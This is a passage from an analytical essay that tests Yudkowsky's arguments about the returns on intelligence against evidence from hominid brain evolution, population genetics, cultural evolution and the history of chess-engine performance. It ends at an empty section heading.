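Yudkowsky also argued from the pace of hominid evolution. If each gain in thinking needed ten times as much natural selection as the one before, *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained relative that walked upright. By his dates, the later step was shorter, taking 1.8 million years against 3.2 million for the earlier one.

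A critic can reply that these three names are arbitrary markers. Nobody knows whether the two steps were equally large gains in thinking, and someone who chose other fossils could get a different ratio. Yudkowsky answered that throat shapes, preserved tools, campfires and a graph of brain sizes all looked to him like evidence of steady or slightly accelerating progress, but he admitted that this argument was not rigorous.

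The evidence on brain size is better now. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, assembled 285 measurements of hominin skull capacity and 431 of body mass. They ran each analysis 1,000 times, varying the family tree, the dates and the body masses within plausible limits. Within species, brains grew over time relative to body size. The growth was slow in early species such as *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in later ones such as *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest among Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also reports accelerating growth.

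Püschel and colleagues think this pattern fits a feedback process, in which larger brains and something like language or technology each favour more of the other. Yudkowsky had suggested feedback between brain size and algorithms, because a small improvement in wiring helps a larger brain more. He compared it to a $1 million innovation that improves everything a company does by 1%, which is a terrible investment for a company worth $10 million and a great one for a company worth $1 billion.

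Others see growth in bursts. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped the fossils into periods of 100,000 years. He found little change between 3.2 and 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million years ago, little change until 700,000 years ago, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also describes frequent periods without change. If returns had been falling steeply, one would expect growth to taper off as brains approached their present size, but none of these accounts shows this.

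The apparent acceleration in brain growth also depends on the unit. Brain volume rose from about 450 cm³ in *Australopithecus* to about 1,000 cm³ in Asian *Homo erectus*, and then to 1,350–1,500 cm³ in modern humans and Neanderthals. The earlier increase was larger in raw volume, but the acceleration is clearer after allowing for body size. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, the early growth was closely linked to heavier bodies, while brains grew more independently of body weight over the last 500,000 years.

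The pace of growth is also weaker evidence about difficulty than it seems. Gingerich estimates that average brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, almost the same rate as that measured in living populations. If a standard deviation is about a tenth of the average, as in people today, changes at this rate in a constant direction would double the brain in about 50 generations. Hominid brains took millions of years to grow, so most of these changes must have cancelled out. The slow growth therefore probably reflects which size was worth having at the time, not how hard it was to make brains larger. Yudkowsky could accept this because he thought that better algorithms were the slow part, but this view can't be checked against fossils, which do not preserve algorithms.

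He also reasoned that if returns had fallen steeply, chimpanzees should have had time to develop strings of words while human ancestors were struggling to get from there to full grammar. Several species should be close behind us in intelligence, just as many animals are poisonous and none has far better poison than all the rest.

Neanderthals were close rivals to our species until about 40,000 years ago. Their brains grew from an average of about 1,240 cm³ around 400,000 years ago to between 1,600 and 1,700 cm³ in some later individuals. But they inherited most of their abilities from the same ancestors as we did, so they are not a clear case of a distant species catching up. Other relatives had much smaller brains. *Homo naledi*, which lived at the same time as Neanderthals, had a brain of 465 to 610 cm³, and the later *Homo floresiensis* had one of about 430 cm³. Chimpanzees may have stayed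 behind because the benefits of extra thinking would not have outweighed its drawbacks. The lack of living rivals is therefore weak evidence about how returns changed in the human line.

### What population genetics rules out

Time is only a rough measure of how much selection took place. As hominids relied more on intelligence, success in raising children would have depended more on brains and less on other traits. If selection on brains became a thousand times as strong after *Homo erectus*, progress could have stayed steady even as the returns on selection fell steeply, just as steady progress in chips can depend on a growing number of engineers.

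Yudkowsky's reply uses two standard formulas from population genetics. Biologists measure a mutation's advantage with a number, s, where s = 0.03 means that its carriers have 3% more offspring than average. A new mutation starts in one individual, and chance usually eliminates it even if it is useful. A useful mutation has a probability of about 2s of reaching fixation, meaning that it spreads through the whole population. When this happens, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population.

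For s = 0.03 and N = 500,000, the probability is 6%. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is 13.12, so the time is 2 × 13.12 / 0.03, or 875 generations. With a population of 10,000 it would be 614 generations, so the time depends much more on the size of the advantage than on the size of the population. The table uses N = 500,000 and generations of 23 years, the figure that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles use for females.

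| Advantage s | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 20,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 200,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2 million |

These numbers limit how far the fitness gained from each mutation can have fallen. A new mutation with an advantage of 0.03% would take about as long to spread as the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. If mutations had a tenth of the advantage, each would be a tenth as likely to spread and would add a tenth as much fitness if it did. With a steady supply of new mutations, fitness would then rise only a hundredth as fast.

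The anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues claimed in 2007 that the rate of genetic change rose a hundredfold after farming began. Yudkowsky thought even an increase of this size would not allow for steeply falling returns per mutation. He added that if selection on brains did become much stronger, the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees should be correspondingly large.

The limit is looser than it looks because it applies only to new mutations that spread one at a time. Many can spread at once if none depends on the others. Selection can also enlarge a brain by making many existing variants slightly more common, without any one of them spreading to everybody, as breeders do when they change an animal's size. The limit is tighter for complex machinery, in which one part is useful only if another is already common. At 875 generations each, only about 90 such changes could have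 followed one another in 1.8 million years. Yudkowsky used this to explain why the human brain still looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, however strong the selection on it may have been.

The formulas also measure gains in fitness, not in thinking ability. In runaway sexual selection, everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly cleverer than the rest, so a tiny gain in thinking ability can bring many more offspring. The thinking ability added by each mutation could then fall steeply while s stayed high. An AI working out how a protein folds would gain no such advantage from being slightly better. Yudkowsky accepted that, to the extent that this happened, we should lower our estimate of the returns that carry over to machines. But he thought that only a "baroque" reading of the evidence could make returns diminish overall.

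González-Forero and Gardner found almost no role for competition between individuals, which is weak evidence against an arms race in cleverness. But their model includes only females competing for food, so it can't test an explanation based on mate choice. Returns in fitness probably did not collapse, but returns in thinking could have fallen much further without leaving a trace in the fossils.

### Hard steps

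Intelligence may also look easier to evolve than it is, because only planets where it evolved have anyone to study the fossils. Some step might be so improbable that it happened on only one planet in billions. Yudkowsky drew on work by Hanson and by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, using a result about these "hard steps" to work out where in our history one could be.

If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks in turn, and some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, nearly all of them will fail. Among the few who succeed, the hundred-hour locks will have taken about as long on average as the ten-hour locks, because a lock that usually takes far longer than the time available is about equally likely to open at any moment within it. The difficulty of the locks determines how many people succeed, but hardly affects how long the successful ones spend on each lock.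 Hard steps in evolution should likewise be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, however much they differ in difficulty.

If there were five hard steps in four billion years, the chance that any particular one took less than 4 million years, roughly the time since *Australopithecus* appeared, is about 0.5%. The chance that it took less than 50 million years, Yudkowsky's figure for the time since our ancestors were about as intelligent as mice, is about 6%. He concluded that the step from *Australopithecus* to humans was too quick to be a hard one. Better candidates would be the origin of life, the origin of many-celled organisms, or something between spiders and lizards.

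The calculation assumes that each step had a roughly constant chance of happening over time. If intelligence had to wait for the environment to change, the dates would reflect that change instead. Still, four million years is so short compared with the history of life that a hidden hard step in the hominid line is unlikely.

Yudkowsky also speculated that a hard step in AI might leave many different self-improving programs stuck at the same point, somewhere below the level of a mouse. The first to get past it might then advance a long way. He had little confidence in this idea, and a step that was hard for natural selection might be easy for an engineer.

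### From natural selection to engineers

Natural selection has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is usually useless and selection can't plan ahead. One exception is in ATP synthase, a molecule that helps supply cells with energy. Engineers can imagine a whole wheel and fix its flaws before building anything. Yudkowsky therefore expected engineers to need less work than natural selection for the same improvements, though natural selection had a long head start. To convey how slow natural selection is, he asked readers to imagine that every 2% improvement to car engines since the Model T had only a 4% chance of spreading and needed a thousand generations to do so.

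Even if engineers always need less work than natural selection, each step may take a different share of the work. Engineers might take 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, although the last step took natural selection comparatively little time. Yudkowsky said he would be astonished by this, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture, and engineers who had built the brain of *Homo erectus* would already have built nearly all of ours. If it did happen, he would guess that the engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain.

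Something like this has happened with language models. They learned from human writing and can produce essays and computer programs without first acquiring a mouse's everyday physical skills. Because engineers did not follow evolution's route, the time between evolution's stages is a poor guide to which improvements engineers will find hard. The hominid record also ends at human ability, so it contains no direct evidence about returns above that level, where an intelligence explosion would have to continue.

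Most of these objections do not affect Yudkowsky's main conclusion, which was more modest. Evolution got from an ape's abilities to a human's with about four times the brain volume, so gains in intelligence don't always require exponentially more hardware. But the hominid record doesn't show that engineers can get similar gains with as little extra hardware. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that adding parameters, the artificial counterpart of synapses, has been central to recent progress in AI. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. The hominid record would also be weaker evidence if humans gained their abilities mainly through culture, as Hanson thinks.

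## Whether the human advantage over chimpanzees was a one-time gain

Yudkowsky raised the objection from culture himself in 2013. Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but that gap doesn't measure how much one better brain adds, because there are also far more humans than chimpanzees and humans communicate much better. He compared the problem to working out how much stocks and bonds each contributed to a portfolio's 20% return, where a larger contribution from stocks means a smaller one from bonds. The more we credit nuclear weapons to writing or a large population, the less we can credit them to larger brains and better algorithms.

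According to the objection, our ancestors gained most of their advantage by becoming able to build on one another's knowledge and to grasp abstractions such as algebra. A species can make each of these changes only once. If these changes explain most of the gap, brain size and better algorithms explain little of it, and we would have no reason to expect a better-designed AI to gain as much over humans as humans gained over chimpanzees. Chollet's argument about civilisation supports the same conclusion.

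### How far across the threshold

Yudkowsky's first reply was that shared knowledge needs a mind able to use it. He thought that even if brain–computer links let chimpanzees pass skills directly to one another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. But people who make the objection can accept this and still argue that humans now have both the minds and the means of sharing, and that nobody can acquire them a second time.

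He then suggested that humans may have barely crossed the threshold, perhaps only 1% of the way, since AIs could copy whole skills and run thousands of Einsteins that share their thoughts. But that first 1% might have brought most of the gain.

Suppose that each of 100 million people can use all of their own work and a fixed share of everyone else's. Each has one person's work to use if they share nothing, about a million people's if they share 1%, and 100 million people's if they share everything. The first 1% multiplies what each person can use by a million, and the other 99% multiplies it by only a hundred. In this model most of the gain is already in the past, but a hundredfold gain remains. A thousand people who shared everything would each have only a thousand people's work to use, far less than each of the 100 million who share 1%, but AIs might not be limited to a thousand copies.

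Yudkowsky also asked why, if only the first step mattered, the printing press and the Industrial Revolution seem to have brought larger gains than speech or writing. This is weak evidence about the press's effect, because the Industrial Revolution began about three centuries later and had other causes, but it is better evidence that culture can bring large gains more than once. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a blog post, goes further. Engineers' genes have hardly changed in a century, but education, computers and the internet have made engineers much more capable, so the post treats the intelligence explosion as already under way. Its criticism that Yudkowsky ignores cultural evolution applies to his argument about Moore's Law, which treats human engineers as constant, but not to his discussion of one-time gains.

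Yudkowsky thought the threshold of abstraction was a much weaker basis for the objection than communication. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a "General Intelligence Theorem" implies that any human-level mind can think about anything thinkable. The theorem seems to be modeled on the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a simple computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replied that someone who can't learn linear algebra could, if immortal and never bored, simulate von Neumann's brain by hand on paper tape and still not understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse could in principle do the same simulation, so this kind of universality doesn't separate humans from mice.

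He granted that every future technology we can imagine seems to be within human understanding, but we could hardly imagine one that wasn't. He also pointed out that every gain from invention is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new inventions keep coming. He was extremely sceptical that all the big thresholds lie in our past, because humans can't expand onto new hardware or rewrite their own code. He admitted that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

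Bostrom gives another reason to think that humans are only just over the threshold for building a civilisation. Culture changes much faster than genes, so our ancestors would have started to build one soon after their brains became good enough. We are therefore probably close to the least intelligent species that could have done it. This is a good reason to expect that greater intelligence is possible, but we can't infer from it how hard the next gain will be.

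### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna have developed the scientific case for culture. They think of a society as a "collective brain", in which people recombine ideas that others have passed on. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares innovators to neurons, because an innovation doesn't depend on one particular person, just as a thought doesn't depend on one particular neuron. People usually understand only part of how their tools work, but they can still improve them by copying whatever works best. Innovation depends on how many people exchange ideas, how accurately they copy and how much their ideas differ. Muthukrishna and Henrich also attribute the size of the human brain partly to feedback between social life and culture, according to the review *Animal and human innovation*.

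Their most famous example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that Tasmanians then gradually lost many of their skills. Nobody in this debate thinks that their brains had changed. One site had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more.

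Henrich's model explains how a smaller population could lose skills. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or experiment, and a larger population is more likely to produce one of these. The average skill changes in each generation by:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of people who can learn from one another, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. Suppose α is 7β for a simple skill and 8β for a harder one. With 2,000 learners, both skills improve, the harder one by only 0.18β per generation. With 1,000 learners, the simple skill still improves by 0.49β, but the harder one declines by 0.52β. This matches Henrich's account of Tasmania, where people kept or improved simple stone tools but lost more complex ones.

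Because of the logarithm, adding people also brings diminishing returns in this model. Each time α rises by one β, the population must be about 2.7 times as large to keep the skill, so the population needed grows exponentially with the skill's difficulty.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected that the result depends on everyone copying the best person. If children copy only their parents, or everyone copies the most common method, population size has no such effect. They cited evidence that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. They added that people can make up for lost experts by practising more. A group that has lost some of its best net fishers may also keep its nets and accept a smaller catch rather than switch to a simpler method.

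In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the 2004 paper had already covered copying from parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. Skills then change more slowly, but the population size at which they start to decline stays the same. The effect vanishes only if nobody ever copies the best person. Henrich and colleagues also argued that the studies their critics cited describe children who learn from their parents first and later copy anyone who does better. This answers the mathematical objection well, but it doesn't show that the model explains Tasmania, which they left to a separate paper.

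The evidence on Tasmania is disputed too. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeology which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions small populations elsewhere that kept highly complex technology. However, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. Collard later co-wrote the critique of Henrich, so at least one researcher has published on both sides of the dispute.

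Experiments have not settled whether larger groups accumulate more skill. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which they did. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four earlier participants. Only participants who saw one person's planes improved over the generations, and they did about as well as people working alone. The larger groups had better planes to copy, but may have had too many to remember.

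All this research compares humans with other humans. It supports the claim that people with the same brains can have very different technology, but it can't show how much of the human advantage over chimpanzees came from culture.

### Children and apes

In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tests covered physical skills, such as finding a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. Others covered social skills, such as copying a solution, following a gaze or working out what someone was trying to do. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tests, the children were right about 74% of the time and both kinds of ape about 35%.

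Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which let them acquire everything else. If so, a toddler is not a generally better thinker than a chimpanzee, and the human advantage comes mostly from what the toddler learns later. But humans ran the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage on the social tests. The children's brains also had years of growth ahead, so equal scores at two and a half don't show that adults without a culture to learn from would reason no better than chimpanzees.

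Apes that grow up among people are a better test, because they have access to human culture. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace had a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky raised in a human home and taught sign language. Nim learned about 125 signs, but his average utterance stayed below two signs, and he often repeated what his teachers had just signed. Kanzi, a bonobo, did much better at understanding speech, responding correctly to 72% of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. But children soon progress beyond that level, which no ape has done.

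Apes may have failed because they lack a special ability to learn from others, or because they can't grasp the ideas. Research on counting suggests that the ideas are at least part of the problem. Ai, a chimpanzee in Japan, learned to match numerals to quantities up to nine, but needed fresh training for each new numeral. Children learn the first few numbers slowly and then understand how the rest follow. This supports Yudkowsky's view that culture can't replace individual ability, but it doesn't show that the ability required a large improvement in the brain.

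### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a different objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, because slightly worse AIs should have nearly as much impact as the best ones. He considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a more sudden change, but still weak. Natural selection, which can't plan ahead, never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so it may have missed simple changes that would have made them much better at both. Human groups gained their advantage over chimpanzee groups almost as a side effect of selection for what helped individuals. But AI developers try to make every system useful, so an AI at the chimpanzee stage would already be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

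Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave only a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. One reason is that culture may become useful suddenly, even if natural selection did not overlook any simple changes. If people copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it survives about ten transmissions on average, but at 95% it survives about twenty. A small improvement in copying can therefore double how long a skill lasts.

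Ngo gave only a 30% chance that AI developers would continually pursue every simple but powerful change. The field had dismissed neural networks for years, for example. If an idea stays overlooked while computing power grows, its eventual discovery could cause a larger jump. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one reader objected that natural selection's skill as a designer is irrelevant because it was not selecting for culture at all. Developers do select for useful AI, the reader argued, so progress in usefulness could be smooth even if they often missed good ideas.

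Yudkowsky answers that natural selection favored ancestors who were good at making stone tools and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also build nuclear plants. Evolving those brains from an ape's took only a modest number of genetic changes. He concludes that some small design changes must bring a very wide range of abilities, whatever the designer was trying to achieve. This is a good argument that such changes exist, but it doesn't show that AI developers will find one suddenly, or that earlier systems won't already have most of the same abilities.

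### What follows for AI

Language models learn from human writing, so they inherit much of human culture. If culture explains most of the human advantage, AI has already received most of this one-time gain. Models would then have to add to human knowledge themselves, and they might do so gradually. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues against expecting a sudden, broad jump in AI abilities by analogy with evolution. Before culture, each generation passed on its genes but not what it had learned, so abilities were bound to rise sharply once each generation could build on the last. Pope points out that AI developers don't discard everything a system has learned after each small change to its design.

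Today's AI systems still lose knowledge in a similar way. What a language model works out during a task usually disappears unless someone saves it in notes or uses it in later training. If developers found a reliable way for millions of copies to keep and share what they learn, the cultural explanation would itself predict another large gain.

Models of culture differ on how much AIs would gain by sharing everything. In Henrich's equation, perfect copying removes the loss α, so even a small group never loses a skill, but it also removes the variation β, so nothing improves. Copies of one AI would have to experiment deliberately to improve, and they might share blind spots. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, inventions can be combined, and the number of tools grows with the square of the population or even its fourth power. Two equal groups that joined would eventually have two to eight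 times as many tools as they had separately. In that model, millions of AIs sharing everything would gain far more than Henrich's logarithm suggests.

If the human advantage came mostly from better individual minds, a better-designed AI could learn much more than its predecessors from the same human writing, as a child learns more than an ape raised in the same home. This happens to some extent, since larger models usually perform much better than smaller ones trained on the same text. But models have mostly improved steadily with size, and have needed far more extra hardware than hominid brains did.

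## What chess programs show

Larger AI models have needed far more hardware than their predecessors, and chess has the longest record of the same pattern. Programmers have worked on chess since the 1950s, the rules have not changed, and figures exist for both the programs' strength and the computing they used. Thorstad cites chess as a field in which exponentially more computing brought only linear gains, while Yudkowsky cites it as one in which software improved faster than hardware. Both claims can be true, but their implications for self-improving machines depend on what chess ratings measure.

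### The Elo scale

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess players use. It predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. If the gap is d points, the stronger player should score 10^(d/400) times as much as the weaker one, counting a draw as half a point each. That ratio is about 1.8 for a gap of 100 points, 3.2 for 200, 10 for 400 and 100 for 800. After each game, both players' ratings move according to how far the result differed from the prediction.

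Elo is a logarithmic scale, so equal rating gains multiply a program's odds against an opponent by equal factors. A program that gains a steady 40 points a year increases its odds against a fixed opponent tenfold every decade.

Only the differences between chess ratings are meaningful, and they are reliable only among players who play each other or share opponents. In July 2021 Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop in public, had a rating of 3,547. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The difference implies odds of about 46 to 1 in Stockfish's favor, but this is an extrapolation, because the best programs had long earned their ratings by playing other programs.

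### The two facts of 2013

Yudkowsky's report listed two facts about chess as possible evidence on returns. One was that each doubling of computing power lets an unchanged program search a constant amount further ahead, which seems to add a constant amount to its Elo rating.

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then judges the positions it reaches. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead (counting both players' moves) would mean judging 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean judging a million. Good programs ignore most of the bad moves, so each extra move ahead adds less work, but it still multiplies the total.

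Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimated that among chess programs written between 1957 and 2019, ten times as much computing was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. The team that built Deep Blue had made a similar estimate, 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, when planning how much hardware it needed to beat Kasparov.

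These returns seem to diminish less sharply when measured in odds rather than Elo. Each tenfold increase in computing adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about four. The odds therefore grow roughly as the 0.6 power of computing, which is still a diminishing return but much faster than logarithmic growth.

Yudkowsky also wrote that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware, particularly once programmers began to publish their code. He compared Deep Blue, rated about 2,700 on 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second, with the 2008 program Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 on 2.4 billion. At 242 rating points per tenfold increase in computing, Deep Blue would have needed about 120 times as much computing to match Rybka. Rybka apparently had only a fifth of Deep Blue's computing, so its software would have been almost 600 times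 as efficient.

### Checking the Deep Blue comparison

The figure of 11.8 billion operations a second for Deep Blue leaves out the hardware that did most of the searching. According to Thompson and colleagues, the machine had 480 specialised chess processors and could examine 200 million positions a second. At that rate, 11.8 billion operations would allow only 59 per position, far too few to work out the legal moves and judge the result. Counting the specialised processors would increase both the estimate of Deep Blue's computing power and the estimated later gain in software efficiency.

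The figure for Rybka, by contrast, is too low. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* identifies the computer used for the 2008 ratings as a Q6600 running at 2.4 GHz, so Yudkowsky's 2.4 billion looks like the chip's clock speed, or cycles per second. The Q6600 had four cores, each able to do several floating-point operations per cycle, so its peak was nearer 38 billion operations a second, more than the figure he gave for Deep Blue. Elsewhere in his report he gave Rybka 2.8 billion operations a second and Deep Blue two billion moves a second, the latter ten times the figure in Thompson and colleagues. Floating-point speed is also a poor measure for chess programs, which work mostly with whole numbers.

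The ratings are hard to compare as well. Rybka's came from 1,251 games against other programs on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. Deep Blue played very few serious games, and the best known are the six against Kasparov in 1997, which it won 3½ to 2½. Kasparov's rating was then about 2,800, so that score corresponds to a rating of about 2,860. If Deep Blue had lost the final game, the same calculation would give about 2,740.

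Rybka 3 also joined the Swedish list at the same time as the faster computer. AI Impacts quotes Katja Grace's 2013 survey of algorithms, which found that the average program on the list gained about 120 points then. The jump on the Swedish list was larger than on lists that had kept their old hardware by roughly the same amount. Some of Rybka's lead over earlier programs was therefore due to its faster machine.

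Yudkowsky's comparison could therefore be off by a large factor in either direction. A fair test has to give different programs the same amount of computing.

### New programs on old computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong contributor Hippke tested how old a computer could be and still play at Deep Blue's level with modern software. He uses "hardware overhang" to mean that computers are already good enough and only the algorithms are lacking. He took Stockfish 8, from 2016, and limited its computation per move to what older machines could have supplied. It reached Deep Blue's level on the equivalent of a 486-DX4, a desktop processor from 1994.

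Hippke gave more detail in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions, and still about 3,000 with the computing power of a Pentium II, a 1997 desktop chip. Commercial programs on such machines at the time were considerably weaker than the best humans. He concluded that nobody would have needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov, and estimated the overhang at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

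This is good evidence that software can improve a great deal on fixed hardware. An AI would need such improvements to improve itself without new chips. It is also the best evidence from chess that there is room above the human level. A 486 carried out at most about 100 million instructions a second, a hundred-millionth of Yudkowsky's estimate for a brain. Kasparov examined only about two moves a second, by Yudkowsky's figure, and relied on recognising good positions. That was remarkably efficient, but a suitable program can match him with far less computing.

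The old computer had some modern advantages, though. Hippke said in a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang* that his run used a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. Stockfish's developers had also tuned the program by playing enormous numbers of test games on modern machines. Somebody in 1994 with the same ideas but only the computers of the time could not have done that tuning.

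### Better programs or bigger computers

A new chess program may be better than an old one at any level of computing power, or it may only be better at using the large computers of its own time. In 2021 Christiano posted *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offering up to $10,000 for an experiment that would measure each kind of progress.

He proposed comparing Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a recent version of Stockfish. The experimenter would first run Fritz on its original hardware and find the least computing power Stockfish needed to beat it, then run Stockfish on its own hardware and find how much Fritz needed to beat it. He imagined that Stockfish might need only 1% of the old hardware's computing power, while Fritz might need 10,000 times that of the new hardware. The first figure would measure general improvement,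 and the second would add the effect of adapting to bigger computers. He also wanted to match the old machine's memory and to exclude, as far as possible, any knowledge that programmers had gained using large computers.

Christiano's distinction matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. Improvements that help only on bigger computers would not contribute to such an explosion, so general improvement is the relevant measure.

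Hippke later ran tests for Christiano with Fritz and Stockfish 8. Christiano concluded that modern algorithms would have let someone win the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. A fiftyfold gain between 1995 and 2016 amounts to one doubling every three to four years. Chips that doubled in power every two years would have improved more than a thousandfold in that time. At the 1995 level of play, then, hardware improved much more than software did.

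The answer probably reverses for modern levels of play. In his comments on Christiano's question, Hippke estimated that doubling the computing adds about 300 rating points when a program has very little, about 70 in the usual range, and only about 30 after roughly ten doublings. An old program would therefore need an enormous amount of computing to match a modern one. Hippke discussed testing this half of the question in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), after searching a large rating list and finding no old program rated on a modern computer.

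Yudkowsky claimed that chess programs play better with modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer than with ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one. This is plausible for strong modern play, which is what he had in mind, but whether software improved faster than hardware depends on the level of play.

### How much of the progress was computing

Thompson and colleagues reached a very different conclusion from Yudkowsky's. They found that differences in computing explain 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs. On average, programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year and used 38% more computing each year. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing, that growth accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points.

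Hippke's rough estimate for the previous 25 years was the reverse, with about 70% of the improvement from algorithms and 30% from computing. He supported it with Stockfish, which had gained about 700 points in eight years on constant hardware, while faster computers would have added about 375. He said computing had grown 400-fold, but at 70 points per doubling, 375 points corresponds to about 40-fold growth, which is also what doubling every 18 months would give over eight years. A reader objected that developers exaggerate these gains by measuring them in games between versions of Stockfish. Hippke also said that Stockfish had improved unusually fast.

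The difference in periods explains part of the disagreement, but the method of Thompson and colleagues probably explains more. Computing and software both improved over the six decades, so a statistical comparison can credit computing with gains that came from better ideas. Their measure of computing in chess is also based on the number of positions a program examines, so making the code faster on the same chip counts as adding computing. They probably did not exaggerate the effect of computing by much, because the Deep Blue team's estimate for faster hardware was close to theirs. But a small exaggeration in the effect of each tenfold increase adds up over eight such increases.

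They found similar patterns in four other fields, and computing explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement across all five. Ten times the computing added 246 Elo points in Go, improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree, and raised protein structure predictions by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. At the oil company BP, it was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of successful wells, while the passage of time lowered that share by 14 points a year because the easy oil had gone. These are linear gains from exponential inputs, but the units differ too much for them all to describe one law of intelligence. For example, a drilling success rate cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot rise by 43 points three times.

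Thompson and colleagues were mainly worried about cost. Exponentially more computing was affordable while chips kept getting cheaper, but if prices stop falling, each further gain will cost ten times as much as the last. Their results are therefore strong evidence that an AI would not gain much by simply renting more of the same hardware. They are weaker evidence about an AI that finds better algorithms, because their method doesn't estimate how much work an algorithmic improvement takes.

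### What the programmers' work bought

Yudkowsky pointed out that chess enthusiasts put far less work into their programs than Intel puts into its chips. Even if software improved more slowly than hardware, each hour of work on software may have produced more improvement. Checking this requires a record of the work, and Christiano also offered up to $1,000 for a plausible estimate of how much people had invested in chess programs over the years.

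Stockfish comes closest to having such a record, because its developers publish their changes and the tests they run on them. Epoch AI used it to estimate the returns parameter r by treating gains in playing strength as gains in efficiency and comparing them with growth in the work put into the program. Efficiency doubles when a new version plays equally well on half the computing. The estimate was about 0.8, which means cumulative work has to grow about 2.4-fold for each doubling of efficiency. If the same returns held for AI research on a fixed stock of chips, software would keep improving but more and more slowly.

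The estimate is too uncertain to rule out an r of 1 or slightly more, at which progress would stop slowing down. Converting Elo into efficiency is one source of error. If doubling the computing power added 50 Elo points instead of 70, the same rise in Elo would represent 40% more doublings of efficiency, and an r of 0.8 would become 1.12. Counting the research work also introduces error, because a volunteer's brilliant idea and a failed adjustment to one number may look alike in the records.

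### Five thousand players against one

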